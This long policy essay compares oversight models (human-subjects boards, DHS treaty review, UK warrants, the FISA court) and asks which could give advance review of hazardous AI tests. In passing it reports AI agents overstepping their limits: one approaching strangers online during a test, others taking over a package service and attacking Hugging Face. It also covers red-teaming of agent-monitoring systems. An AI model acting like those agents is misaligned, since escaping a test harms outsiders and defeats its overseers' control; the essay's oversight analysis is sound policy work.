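The board in this example has examined how the study affects the volunteers. The Common Rule's conditions for approval do not require it to ask whether the model can reach the internet, who may copy the transcripts, or which agency will use the results. The laboratory's security officers deal with the transcripts, but quite possibly nobody independent considers the other two questions.

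The memorandum doesn't limit the grounds for an appeal, so the outside member could dissent over an open internet connection and appeal to the Secretary. But the Secretary could answer that the board's job is to protect the volunteers, and the text of the Common Rule would support that answer.

The Energy Department's order goes slightly further than the Common Rule. It also requires a human-subjects office or a board to decide whether studies that deliberately change people's surroundings, with or without their knowledge, are research on human subjects. If testers planned to let an agent approach real strangers online, this provision might bring the plan to the office's attention. It wouldn't help if an agent approached strangers on its own initiative, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test.

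The radiation committee found a similar gap in the rules for environmental releases. Between 1948 and 1952 the government had deliberately released radiation into the environment in secret, exposing people outside laboratories. The committee found that events raising the same concerns could still take place in secret under the laws of the 1990s. It recommended that an independent panel review any planned release that involved secrecy.

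The government refused. Its working group argued that such releases were extremely rare, that a new panel would struggle to match the enforcement powers of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and that more bureaucracy would not necessarily make the public safer. The EPA agreed instead to keep a permanent file of its classified environmental reviews and to give Congress information on request. It had previously kept no records of releases it had reviewed partly or wholly in secret.

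This choice was defensible for radiation because a regulator with legal powers already existed. It is a poor model for AI agents that might escape from a test, because the nearest equivalent to the EPA would be CISA, which protects civilian networks but is also one of the agencies in charge of the classified benchmarking. The argument that such incidents are rare is also weaker for AI, since OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed incidents involving outsiders within a single summer.

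### A reviewer who needs the government's permission

The outside member can read the file only because the government has granted them a clearance. The radiation committee did not think this ruled out independence, since it wanted everyone on the panel it proposed to have a clearance. But that panel would have included several outsiders who could discuss classified concerns with one another. A lone outside member may have nobody to consult except the officials who want the study to go ahead.

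Ordinary review boards have a milder version of the problem. A hospital usually appoints the outside member of its own board, and boards still refuse or change studies. But a hospital's outside member can resign and tell a newspaper why in general terms, while a member who did that after a classified review might commit a crime. The government can also end a cleared member's role by withdrawing the clearance, and the member may find it hard to tell whether a difficult vote was the reason.

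Most candidates who already hold clearances have worked for the government or its contractors. They may be excellent reviewers, since a retired weapons scientist would spot a bad proxy task faster than a priest or a schoolteacher. But experts who have spent their careers in secret programmes may no longer notice things that would shock everyone else, and that the citizen representatives on the committee's panel might have noticed.

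A cleared outsider is probably independent enough to insist on a better consent form or a counsellor, but probably not to block a study that the Energy Secretary and the intelligence agencies badly want. It would help to have someone outside the department appoint this person for a fixed term, and to add a second outside member.

Under the 2016 notice, a board could also request a waiver to review a classified project in an unclassified manner, if it thought it could do so thoroughly and the human-subjects managers and the intelligence office agreed. The waiver would have let people without clearances take part, but it also lifted the notice's other requirements for that study, including the dissenting member's appeal. The 2026 order has no such provision, though the Secretary can grant exemptions. For the biology study, the department could give an uncleared ethicist the consent form, the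 arrangements for leaving and the aftercare plan, keep the threat assessment and the marking rubric for cleared members, and let any of them appeal.

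## Do other secret programmes need independent approval in advance?

Some do. In Britain and the United States, a judge from outside the agency must approve many of the most intrusive kinds of secret surveillance before they begin. The US Department of Homeland Security also reviews its biodefence projects in advance to make sure they comply with the treaty against biological weapons, but the reviewers are all senior officials of the same department.

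### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In the New York Times article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) revealed that the United States had spent several years on secret research into biological weapons. The projects copied the main steps that a state or a terrorist would take to build an arsenal. Officials said they wanted to understand the threat better.

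The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, describes the three projects. In Project Bacchus, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency used off-the-shelf materials to build a plant that could produce microbes resembling anthrax. In Clear Vision, the CIA set out to build and test a small Soviet-model germ bomb. In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to engineer a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russians had developed.

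The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has two main prohibitions, reprinted in *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland, 2009). One covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, so a government may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine. The other covers weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", and has no exception for protective work.

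Bacchus is fairly easy to defend because its microbes stood in for dangerous ones, much like the proxy tasks in an AI test. Jefferson is harder to defend. A small amount of the strain might show whether a vaccine still worked, but scientists would first have to make a very dangerous germ. According to MDWiki's *Project Jefferson*, Pentagon lawyers reviewed the plan and decided that it complied with the treaty.

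A literal reader of the treaty could say that Clear Vision broke it, because a copy of a Soviet germ bomb is a device designed for hostile use, whoever builds it. The best reply is that the CIA designed its copy for measurement and never meant to use it in war. But the project's legality then depends on the CIA's intentions, which nobody outside a secret programme can check. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* places threat assessment in a wide grey area between what the treaty bans and what it permits.

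The secrecy made the dispute worse. Parties to the treaty exchange yearly declarations to build confidence, but the United States left Clear Vision out of its declarations, according to *Project Clear Vision*, a copy of a wiki article. American allies said privately that they were angry and would have objected openly if not for their sympathy after the attacks of 11 September, the Acronym Institute reports. The Pentagon's legal review of Jefferson apparently did little to reassure them.

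Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, traces a related problem to the Second World War. In 1942, American scientific advisers had little intelligence about enemy germ weapons programmes, so they assumed that the enemy had probably already made any advance the Americans could make. In fact Germany had no such programme, and the American and British efforts became larger and far more sophisticated than anything in Germany or Japan. Okutani worries that modern threat research could repeat the mistake by creating dangers that nobody else has created.

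AI testers could make the same mistake during elicitation. A tester who imagines an extremely skilled attacker has a reason to build better attack software than any real attacker owns. A reviewer could ask for evidence that such an attacker exists. At a 2008 meeting on treaty compliance, a participant proposed a similar rule for biology, under which making a new pathogen for threat assessment would breach the treaty unless credible evidence showed that somebody had already made it. Other participants objected that civilian health agencies routinely make new pathogens for peaceful research, and the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland records no agreement on the point.

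### Homeland Security's treaty review

In August 2005, Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff ordered his department to check its research against arms control treaties. Officials had to assess each relevant project at the start, before they approved any funding, and again after any significant change. The department was setting up a centre to study how terrorists might use germs, and some of that work was secret.

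In the procedure that the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland and Okutani describe, the project's leader writes a summary explaining why the work is necessary and whether it responds to particular intelligence. The leader also answers 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the project would make a germ more harmful or use a chamber for testing sprays. A compliance office then reviews the answers. Its assessors, none of whom work on the project, include microbiologists, economists and intelligence analysts.

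The office sorts projects into three categories:

| Category | Typical project | What the reviewers receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raises no treaty concern | A summary of two or three paragraphs |
| 2 | Might look suspicious, for example because it studies how to spread a germ | A summary and a briefing from the compliance officer |
| 3 | Involves an "experiment of concern", or quantities or equipment that could raise questions about its purpose | Briefings from the compliance officer and the head of the project; every reviewer must sign |

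The Compliance Review Group carries out the reviews and meets two or three times a year. The department's Deputy Secretary chairs it. The General Counsel and the heads of policy and of science and technology are also members, and the Deputy Secretary has added the heads of intelligence and health. The head of science and technology runs the research directorate and is also the group's executive secretary, so the official with the most to gain from an approval helps organise the review.

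All members of the group must agree. If they can't, the Secretary decides after hearing the dissenting views. Scientists generally may not start a project until the group approves it, though they can begin an urgent Category 1 project and get approval later. Each approved project receives a letter requiring a new review if the plan changes significantly.

Besides treaty compliance, the group discusses a project's wider risks and whether the work should be classified. The compliance office also considers whether a lawful project would alarm outsiders or is too risky. The group's remit is therefore broader than that of an institutional review board, which has to disregard the long-range effects of the knowledge a study produces.

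Brandt Pasco, who managed the compliance office, defended the system to a Senate subcommittee in about 2009. In *The Role of the Department of Homeland Security’s Science and Technology Directorate*, he calls the review "objective and independent" and points out that a project's sponsors have to demonstrate a peaceful purpose. The group had approved 368 projects in Category 1, 18 in Category 2 and 22 in Category 3. The department had also twice ordered laboratories to stop work because of serious breaches of laboratory regulations, not because of the treaty.

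His testimony gives no number for projects that the group refused or sent back. By February 2008, no disagreement had reached the Secretary. Perhaps the compliance office had fixed the doubtful projects before the group saw them. But by July 2007 the group had met only four times and reviewed hundreds of projects, so its members can't have spent long on most of them.

These accounts are at least 17 years old. According to undated slides from the Department of Homeland Security, the office covers eight areas, including treaty compliance and research on human subjects, and must clear projects that use dangerous germs and toxins.

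### The dispute over outside reviewers

The department consults outsiders, but they have little power. In 2007, Battelle, the contractor that runs the germ research centre, created a scientific council to review the centre's work. The members' names were not announced. Members could raise concerns about a project but had no authority to recommend changes, Okutani found. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the department's method for ranking threats but not its findings.

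Okutani praises the amount of internal checking but objects that people outside the government still knew little about what the researchers were doing, or why. She contrasts this with the army's biodefence research after 1969, which was unclassified except for some results. Foreign scientists worked in its main laboratory, and joint projects abroad helped produce a vaccine for Argentine haemorrhagic fever. The army maintained this openness even after anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility in 1979.

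At the 2008 meeting, many participants opposed a formal review even by another American agency. They argued that government scientists take the treaty seriously, that colleagues would notice a breach and that agencies already consult one another informally. They also expected such a review to cause delays and take up too much staff time. Others wanted several agencies to review the few projects closest to the legal limit, because an agency has an obvious conflict of interest when it judges its own work.

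The workload objection is weak against that narrower proposal. Pasco's figures include only 40 projects in Categories 2 and 3 over about four years, or roughly ten a year. Several agencies could surely find time for that many reviews, although the reviewers would all still work for the government.

In Canada, three experts from outside government, all with Secret clearances, examine the defence ministry's biological and chemical work each year. The ministry and the armed forces choose the chair from the existing members, and the chair picks new members from nominations by scientific societies. The experts hear about every project, including the classified ones, and can talk privately with staff away from the laboratory. They publish a yearly report on the unclassified work.

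The Canadian experts audit the programme but don't approve projects in advance, so work goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Still, they have done much of what critics call impractical. They have security clearances and have read the secret files every year without belonging to the ministry, and worried staff have had a way to speak to them without a manager present.

### Britain's double lock

Surveillance law gives outsiders much more power. When a British intelligence agency wants to use one of its most intrusive powers, such as intercepting calls or hacking a device, it applies to a minister for a warrant. If the minister agrees, a judicial commissioner must review and approve the decision before the warrant can be issued, according to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). This two-stage approval is called the double lock.

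The commissioners are serving or retired senior judges. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, they consider whether the warrant is necessary and whether the intrusion is proportionate to its purpose. They apply the principles a court uses to review a government decision, rather than substituting their own judgement for the minister's. Critics have called this too deferential, but the commissioners must still examine necessity and proportionality closely enough to meet the Act's duties on privacy. If a commissioner refuses approval, the applicant can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide.

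Judges don't usually know how a new hacking tool works, so the Act also created a Technology Advisory Panel. Its experts advise on changes in technology and on how to use the powers with less intrusion into privacy. Agencies have also briefed commissioners well before submitting a novel or contentious application, which gives the judges time to learn the subject.

In an urgent case, such as an immediate threat to life, the agency can start with the minister's approval alone. A commissioner must then approve or quash the warrant by the end of the third working day after it is issued. A commissioner who refuses can order officials to destroy whatever they have collected.

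A single warrant can cover a lot of activity. *Policy background*, part of the official notes to a 2024 law that amended the Act, describes six-month warrants for bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of information about many people. The commissioner doesn't approve each search of such a dataset. Police forces have also sought "thematic" hacking warrants, which cover a group of targets with something in common. Commissioners refused some of these in 2019.

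The published figures are a poor measure of how strict the judges are. Public authorities received just under 360,000 authorisations in 2023, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025), and commissioners refused few applications, as in earlier years. That total covers every power, including many that don't need the double lock, so it can't be used to calculate how often the judges refuse. Starmer (2025) told Parliament when he presented the report for 2024 that the office oversees more than 600 public authorities. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, raises some concerns in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* but finds a "generally strong culture of compliance".

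### The American surveillance court

In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, approves secret surveillance for foreign intelligence. Its members are ordinary federal judges whom the Chief Justice assigns for limited terms. They usually hear only from the government, because telling the target about the hearing would reveal the surveillance.

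Since 2015, the court has been able to call on outside advisers, known as amici curiae ("friends of the court"), who are eligible to see classified information. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the judges must appoint one unless they find it inappropriate. The adviser can argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain a technology. The courts must publish the number of appointments, the advisers' names and the number of times judges decided against appointing one, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

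An adviser can change the outcome. Reason's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes a plan to use intelligence to check people who want to enter the country. An adviser warned the court that these checks might expose the identities of Americans. Limits followed, and the NSA now generally gives out an American's name in these checks only if that is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking. The writer supports the surveillance programme and fears that the limits go too far, so his complaint is quite good evidence that the adviser made a difference.

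The court approves some programmes as a whole. Section 702 of the surveillance law has let the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The judges review the rules for choosing targets and handling the data. They issued three Section 702 orders in 2025, including one for a new programme on drug trafficking, according to ExecutiveGov.

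The executive branch decides what to declassify, so it largely controls how much of the court's reasoning the public sees. In 2026, the campaign group Demand Progress complained that the administration appeared to have missed a deadline, set by Senate intelligence leaders, for declassifying an opinion about continuing violations of Section 702.

### Why few refusals can mean two different things

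The court's record for 2025 looks completely different depending on when the counting starts. A letter to Congress from the Department of Justice (2026) gives both counts for electronic surveillance and physical searches:

| | Final applications | Proposed applications |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 254, of which 250 sought electronic surveillance | 257 |
| Approved without change | 242 of the 250 | 157 |
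| Modified | 8 of the 250 | 82 |
| Denied in part | None reported | 15 |
| Denied in full | None reported | 3 |

By the first count, the court approved all 250 requests for electronic surveillance and changed about 3% of them. The second count found 100 of 257 cases (39%) in which the government did not get exactly what it first asked for.

The gap comes from a rule that the government must submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court can then ask questions, and the government may rewrite the application, or withdraw it after learning that the judges won't approve it. By the time it files the final version, it usually has good reason to expect approval. Quoting only the first count makes the court look like a rubber stamp, but the second count can also mislead, because it treats a modification that protects hundreds of people the same as one that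 corrects a date.

Even a perfect count of refusals wouldn't measure how good the reviewers are. Suppose a careful agency submits 100 applications, one of which is bad, and an alert judge refuses that one. A careless agency submits 100, 20 of which are bad, and an inattentive judge refuses only one of the bad ones. Both judges refuse 1% of applications, but the second approves 19 bad ones.

To tell the two judges apart, somebody has to find out what happened after approval. Leveson's office inspects how agencies use their powers, so it may find cases that a commissioner should have refused. An auditor could also ask new reviewers to judge a sample of approved applications without knowing the first result. Neither check is possible with the Homeland Security figures, because Pasco gave the subcommittee figures only for approvals.

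Requiring approval may also deter people from asking for it. Reason reports that FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. Staff of the American privacy board thought that new rules were deterring unnecessary searches but worried that agents had also become reluctant to make proper ones. An AI review panel might likewise deter testers from proposing difficult but valuable tests, even if it never refused one. To detect this, the panel would need to ask testers which ideas they had dropped and why.

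### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

That privacy board, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reviews counterterrorism programmes but can't approve or stop them. Congress created it after the attacks of 2001. It has five seats, and members need Senate confirmation, serve staggered six-year terms and may not work elsewhere in the executive branch.

In January 2025, the Trump administration fired the board's three Democratic members. This left the board with one Republican, too few for the quorum it needs to act, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties*. Two of the three sued, and a federal judge ruled in their favour that May (Newsday, 2025). The case then went to an appeals court.

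The case was still pending in mid-November 2026. The fired members' lawyer told the judges that Congress had shown it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the President's Executive Office and deleting a crucial clause from its founding law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter may make that argument harder to win. A Bureaucracy Times blog post, *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), describes the decision as the end of job protection for the heads of independent agencies. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) argues for the fired members and warns that the case could affect other agencies.

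The board's staff have kept working. In April 2026, they published the report on Section 702 that recorded the fall in FBI searches, just before Congress was due to vote on renewing the programme. Staff can still read secret files and report on them, as long as they are allowed to. But they have less protection than Senate-confirmed members with fixed terms, and the firings suggest that even those members have less protection than they thought.

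The loss of the quorum also worried people abroad. Travis LeBlanc, one of the fired members, told Just Security that an agreement allowing companies to send Europeans' personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board's independent reports. A national body that reviewed secret AI tests might also reassure other governments, but they would probably stop trusting it if a President could remove all its members in a day.

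### The four models compared

| Model | Is the reviewer outside the agency? | Can the reviewer stop the work? | Is there an opposing voice? | Is anything published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's treaty review | No | Yes, before it starts | Nobody has that job; members can dissent | No regular report found; testimony gave some totals |
| Canada's defence experts | Yes | No | Nobody has that job; staff can raise concerns privately | A yearly report on unclassified work |
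| Britain's double lock | Yes | Yes, though in urgent cases only after the work has begun | No | A yearly report |
| America's surveillance court | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, when the judges appoint an adviser | Yearly figures, advisers' names and some opinions |

The court does best on these tests, mainly because it sometimes hears from a person whose job is to disagree with the government. In the other models, the reviewer has to think of objections without help. The 1997 rules on classified human research fall in between. They put one cleared outsider on the board and let any member appeal, but they don't require anyone to argue against the study.

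These tests don't cover the reviewer's expertise. A Homeland Security microbiologist might spot a dangerous experiment that a judge would approve, and a judge who knows nothing about software could easily accept a bad sandbox. The tests also don't cover whether the reviewer hears about everything. A judge can refuse a hacking warrant only if somebody applies for one, and testers can't request permission in advance for something an agent does unexpectedly.

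### Features that AI testing could borrow

An agency head could adopt most of the Homeland Security procedure now, without a new law. AI testers would answer a short list of questions about each plan: whether the model can reach the internet, whether its filters are off, whether the test shares a service or login details with other tests, whether there will be volunteers, who keeps the transcripts, and who learns about new software flaws. A test that puts written questions to a model on an isolated machine would be in Category 1. A test of an agent with open internet access and no filters would be in Category 3, and every reviewer would have to sign.

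The rule on significant changes would be especially useful. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have needed a new review before it restarted its cyber tests in July, because agents had taken over its package service.

Homeland Security already has staff who do this kind of work, and its agency CISA helps run the classified cyber benchmarking. But the 2005 directive concerns arms control treaties. A test of an AI model's hacking skills doesn't normally raise a question under the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so the Secretary would have to extend the procedure to AI tests. The group would also have to meet more than two or three times a year, since the government may have a covered model for only 30 days.

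Britain's urgent procedure would be a bad fit for the riskiest tests, although it looks like an answer to short deadlines. A commissioner who quashes a warrant can have the intercepted messages destroyed, but nobody can undo an attack that an escaped agent has carried out on a hospital. Homeland Security's narrower exception, which lets only urgent Category 1 projects start early, is more sensible for AI.

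Approving whole programmes could solve the problem of having too many tests to review one by one. A panel could approve the rules for a class of tests each year, much as the surveillance court does under Section 702, and an inspector could then check actual tests against those rules.

For each Category 3 test, an agency could also ask an outsider with a security clearance to argue against the plan, and could let scientific societies nominate candidates for this role, as Canada does. It could publish how many plans the reviewers approved, changed and refused, counting from each plan's first draft. These steps need only the agency's cooperation, but an agency head who adopted them could drop them when a test became politically important.

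Only a law can make review hard to avoid. The British and American warrant schemes have force because intercepting people's messages without lawful authority is generally a crime. The treaty review has a little of the same force, because Homeland Security tells its scientists that working on an unreviewed project may break the criminal law that implements the treaty. But a government that tests a model on its own computers usually needs nobody's permission. A President could require permission by executive order, but that President or the next could cancel it.

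A statute could also give reviewers fixed terms and a right to see the files. The fate of the privacy board suggests that this may not be enough to protect reviewers inside the American executive branch. Federal judges are much safer, because a President can't fire them. But American courts normally decide legal disputes and warrant applications, and a law asking them to supervise experiments might face a constitutional challenge.

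Judges would also need a legal standard to apply. Surveillance judges decide whether the law allows an intrusion, and treaty reviewers decide whether a quantity of germs has a peaceful justification. No law sets how much risk to other people's computers is acceptable in order to measure a model's hacking skills better. Congress or Parliament would have to write that standard first, and the judge would need technical advisers to assess whether a particular sandbox meets it.

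## What advance review do AI developers and evaluators have now?

ARC Evals, the evaluator now called METR, once set up a committee to advise on its most dangerous experiments. Developers have since promised some outside evaluators much deeper access to their models and records, and six companies have committed in a White House accord to work with external auditors. But none of these newer arrangements, as the companies and the press describe them, requires an outsider to approve the plan for a hazardous test before it begins.

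### The ARC Evals committee

ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, an undated announcement, gives two reasons for the committee: experiments designed to detect dangerous abilities could themselves do harm without proper supervision, and publishing the full details of the methods could help others develop those abilities.

ARC Evals kept the main responsibility for its own conduct. It required that the risks it imposed on society be small compared with those AI developers impose, and that they come with proportionate benefits. The comparison with developers is a weak limit, because an evaluator could take bigger risks each year and still meet it as long as developers' models became more dangerous too. The requirement of proportionate benefits is more useful, because it gives a committee a reason to ask what an experiment would teach.

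The committee's job was to advise on the decisions and activities that could do the most catastrophic damage. It could not legally bind ARC Evals, but it could criticise it publicly if it thought ARC Evals was failing in its responsibility. That could be a strong deterrent, because developers and governments have little reason to work with an evaluator whose own advisers call it reckless.

The threat works only if the committee hears about an experiment in time and may talk about it afterwards. The announcement doesn't require ARC Evals to submit every hazardous plan or to wait for advice before starting. If a developer's contract made the details of a test confidential, ARC Evals might also need the developer's consent to show them to the committee, and a committee member who signed the same contract could criticise the test only in vague terms.

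ARC Evals, which became METR in December 2023, appointed the initial members itself, and it is unclear whether any still serve. METR's list of its updates from June 2023 to November 2026 does not mention the committee, its advice or any public criticism. The committee may still give advice privately, but outsiders have no good reason to rely on it.

### Who approves a developer's own tests?

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks. METR, which tracks them, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among these companies, and says the frameworks share commitments to evaluate and mitigate severe risks. In these frameworks, a dangerous-capability evaluation is a precaution against the model. A company that has promised to run the test has already decided that it should happen, and the framework mainly covers what to do about the result.

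The company therefore tends to decide for itself whether to start or resume a particular test, as OpenAI did when it restarted its cyber tests in July. The voluntary practices that US agencies published in October also leave that decision to the company.

The UK AI Security Institute also approves its own plans, although external advisers comment on them first. The advisers could have asked about internet access before the July test, but the institute's commitment to ethical oversight didn't require anyone to ask, because it concerns research with human participants.

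### Reviewing a release and reviewing a test

Much of what developers call external review concerns a model's release or a company's overall risk. For example, METR published summaries of its pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Evaluators doing this kind of work run tests themselves, so they need a reviewer as much as the developer does.

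METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one section of Anthropic's February report, on AI that automates AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. This is good evidence that an outsider with access to a company will sometimes contradict it in public. But METR was judging a finished argument about risk, and any harm from the underlying tests had already happened by then.

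Release reviews can also miss the most dangerous tests. A rule requiring outside review before release would not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released.

Some recent work comes closer to checking whether tests are safe to run. In the spring of 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research staff did the same at OpenAI and published the results in October. Fixing these weaknesses makes many later tests safer, but such checks don't determine whether a given test needs internet access or what its volunteers should know.

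### What evaluators may say

METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says this work was not an audit. The testers also never had access to the final version of GPT-4, which had abilities that the earlier versions lacked.

Evaluators have gained some freedom since then, but contracts still restrict them. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately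 describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the pressure that remains. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits over six days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and METR and Redwood edited its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers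 from inviting outsiders after serious incidents affected their judgement when they wrote and redacted the report.

An advance reviewer would face the same pressure with less protection. An investigator who writes about a known attack has a public event to explain, and readers will notice if the explanation is missing. If a reviewer objects to a test and the company drops it, the public has no event to ask about, and the contract may prevent the reviewer from ever mentioning the test.

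### Proposals for access and audits

Two papers from January 2026 propose common terms for what outsiders should see. Charnock and colleagues, who sort access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box, combine those grades with information about the model to define three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
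| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

The information could include training data, the company's own test results and details of its safeguards. They believe the levels match the meanings of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give external evaluators adequate access, information and time. To protect secrets, they suggest measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, escorts and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not copy them.

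These levels indicate how well an evaluator can measure a model, but they are a poor guide to what an ethics reviewer needs. White-box access does not show whether a test environment is sealed. A reviewer might do better with the complete test plan, network diagram and consent form, and no access to the model. Companies should find these documents easier to share, because they usually reveal less about how the model was built.

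In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole company, including the products it sells, how it makes safety decisions and how it uses models internally. Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, express how confident readers can be in an audit. They recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a baseline. Their near-term goal for the leading developers is AAL-2, which involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

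The paper proposes letting auditors interview staff and read governance records. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full version. The paper also proposes disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body to oversee the auditors.

An audit like this could examine a company's procedure for approving hazardous tests, which would be an improvement even if the auditor never saw an individual plan. The auditor might find, for example, that the manager who needs the results also decides whether the sandbox is safe. Brundage and colleagues also want a new review after a serious incident, much as Homeland Security requires one after a significant change to a project. Such a rule could have delayed OpenAI's restart in July only if it had also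 required the company to wait for the auditor's answer.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies promised to let evaluators work inside their offices, which they call embedding.

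Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may still do honest work, but a harsh finding could threaten a commercial relationship far larger than the evaluation.

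METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gives evaluators deep access and has them report their evidence and conclusions because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, some of which would help malicious actors or competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters report, adds that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

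Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they can publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | Their findings, with redactions they can challenge publicly | None |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

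The third tier is a large improvement on METR's early agreements. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted text.

METR's independence is also limited, but in different ways from Faculty's. METR is funded by donations, while AI companies supply it with model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. If a company withdrew that support, METR could still pay its staff but would lose much of what makes its work valuable. The UK AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders, and the institute has said it intends to have METR review the July incident. METR might well criticise the institute anyway, but a review by a group the institute funds is not fully independent, and a reviewer with no such tie would be more convincing.

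### The external auditor in the White House accord

The White House accord also promises that an independent auditor or evaluator will assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work. The auditor will report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

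The companies have since agreed to some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026. By the same date, they are to announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 and have committed to minimum internal standards by then. All of this is still voluntary, and it is too early to know whom the companies will hire.

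The controls on unexpected access address what went wrong in the summer. An auditor who routinely checked each sandbox's connections could find a mistake like Anthropic's before the next test.

### Would any of these people see a test plan?

METR's staff at Anthropic have nearly the same access as the risk assessment teams, so they would probably come across plans for hazardous tests, or could ask for them. If they noticed that a partner's test environment was online, they could tell Anthropic the same day. If Anthropic ignored them, they could later publish that they had warned it. That would give METR much the same power over Anthropic that ARC Evals once gave a committee over itself, with the advantage that METR would know what was going on.

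Anthropic hasn't announced any duty to send METR its plans or wait for an answer. Six people who are already assessing a company's overall risk can't read everything, so a plan could easily go ahead before anyone from METR saw it.

The other arrangements are further from advance review. SecureBio is examining the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, which covers work Anthropic has already done. The accord's auditor will assess controls across a whole company, and would see an individual plan only if the company or the auditor chose to include it. OpenAI has proposed that companies and assessors agree on scope and access before testing begins. That would produce a useful written agreement early, but only the people who want to run the test would sign it.

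A company could close much of this gap without new institutions. It could send the plans for its riskiest tests to an embedded evaluator and require a written answer within a few days. If the evaluator objected, the board committee would decide whether the test went ahead. The directors would often lack technical knowledge, and they answer to shareholders who may want the model quickly. But a manager who wanted to run a test with the filters off despite the objection would have to justify it to them in writing, and some managers would choose to disconnect the test from the internet instead.

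### Federally funded research centres as assessors

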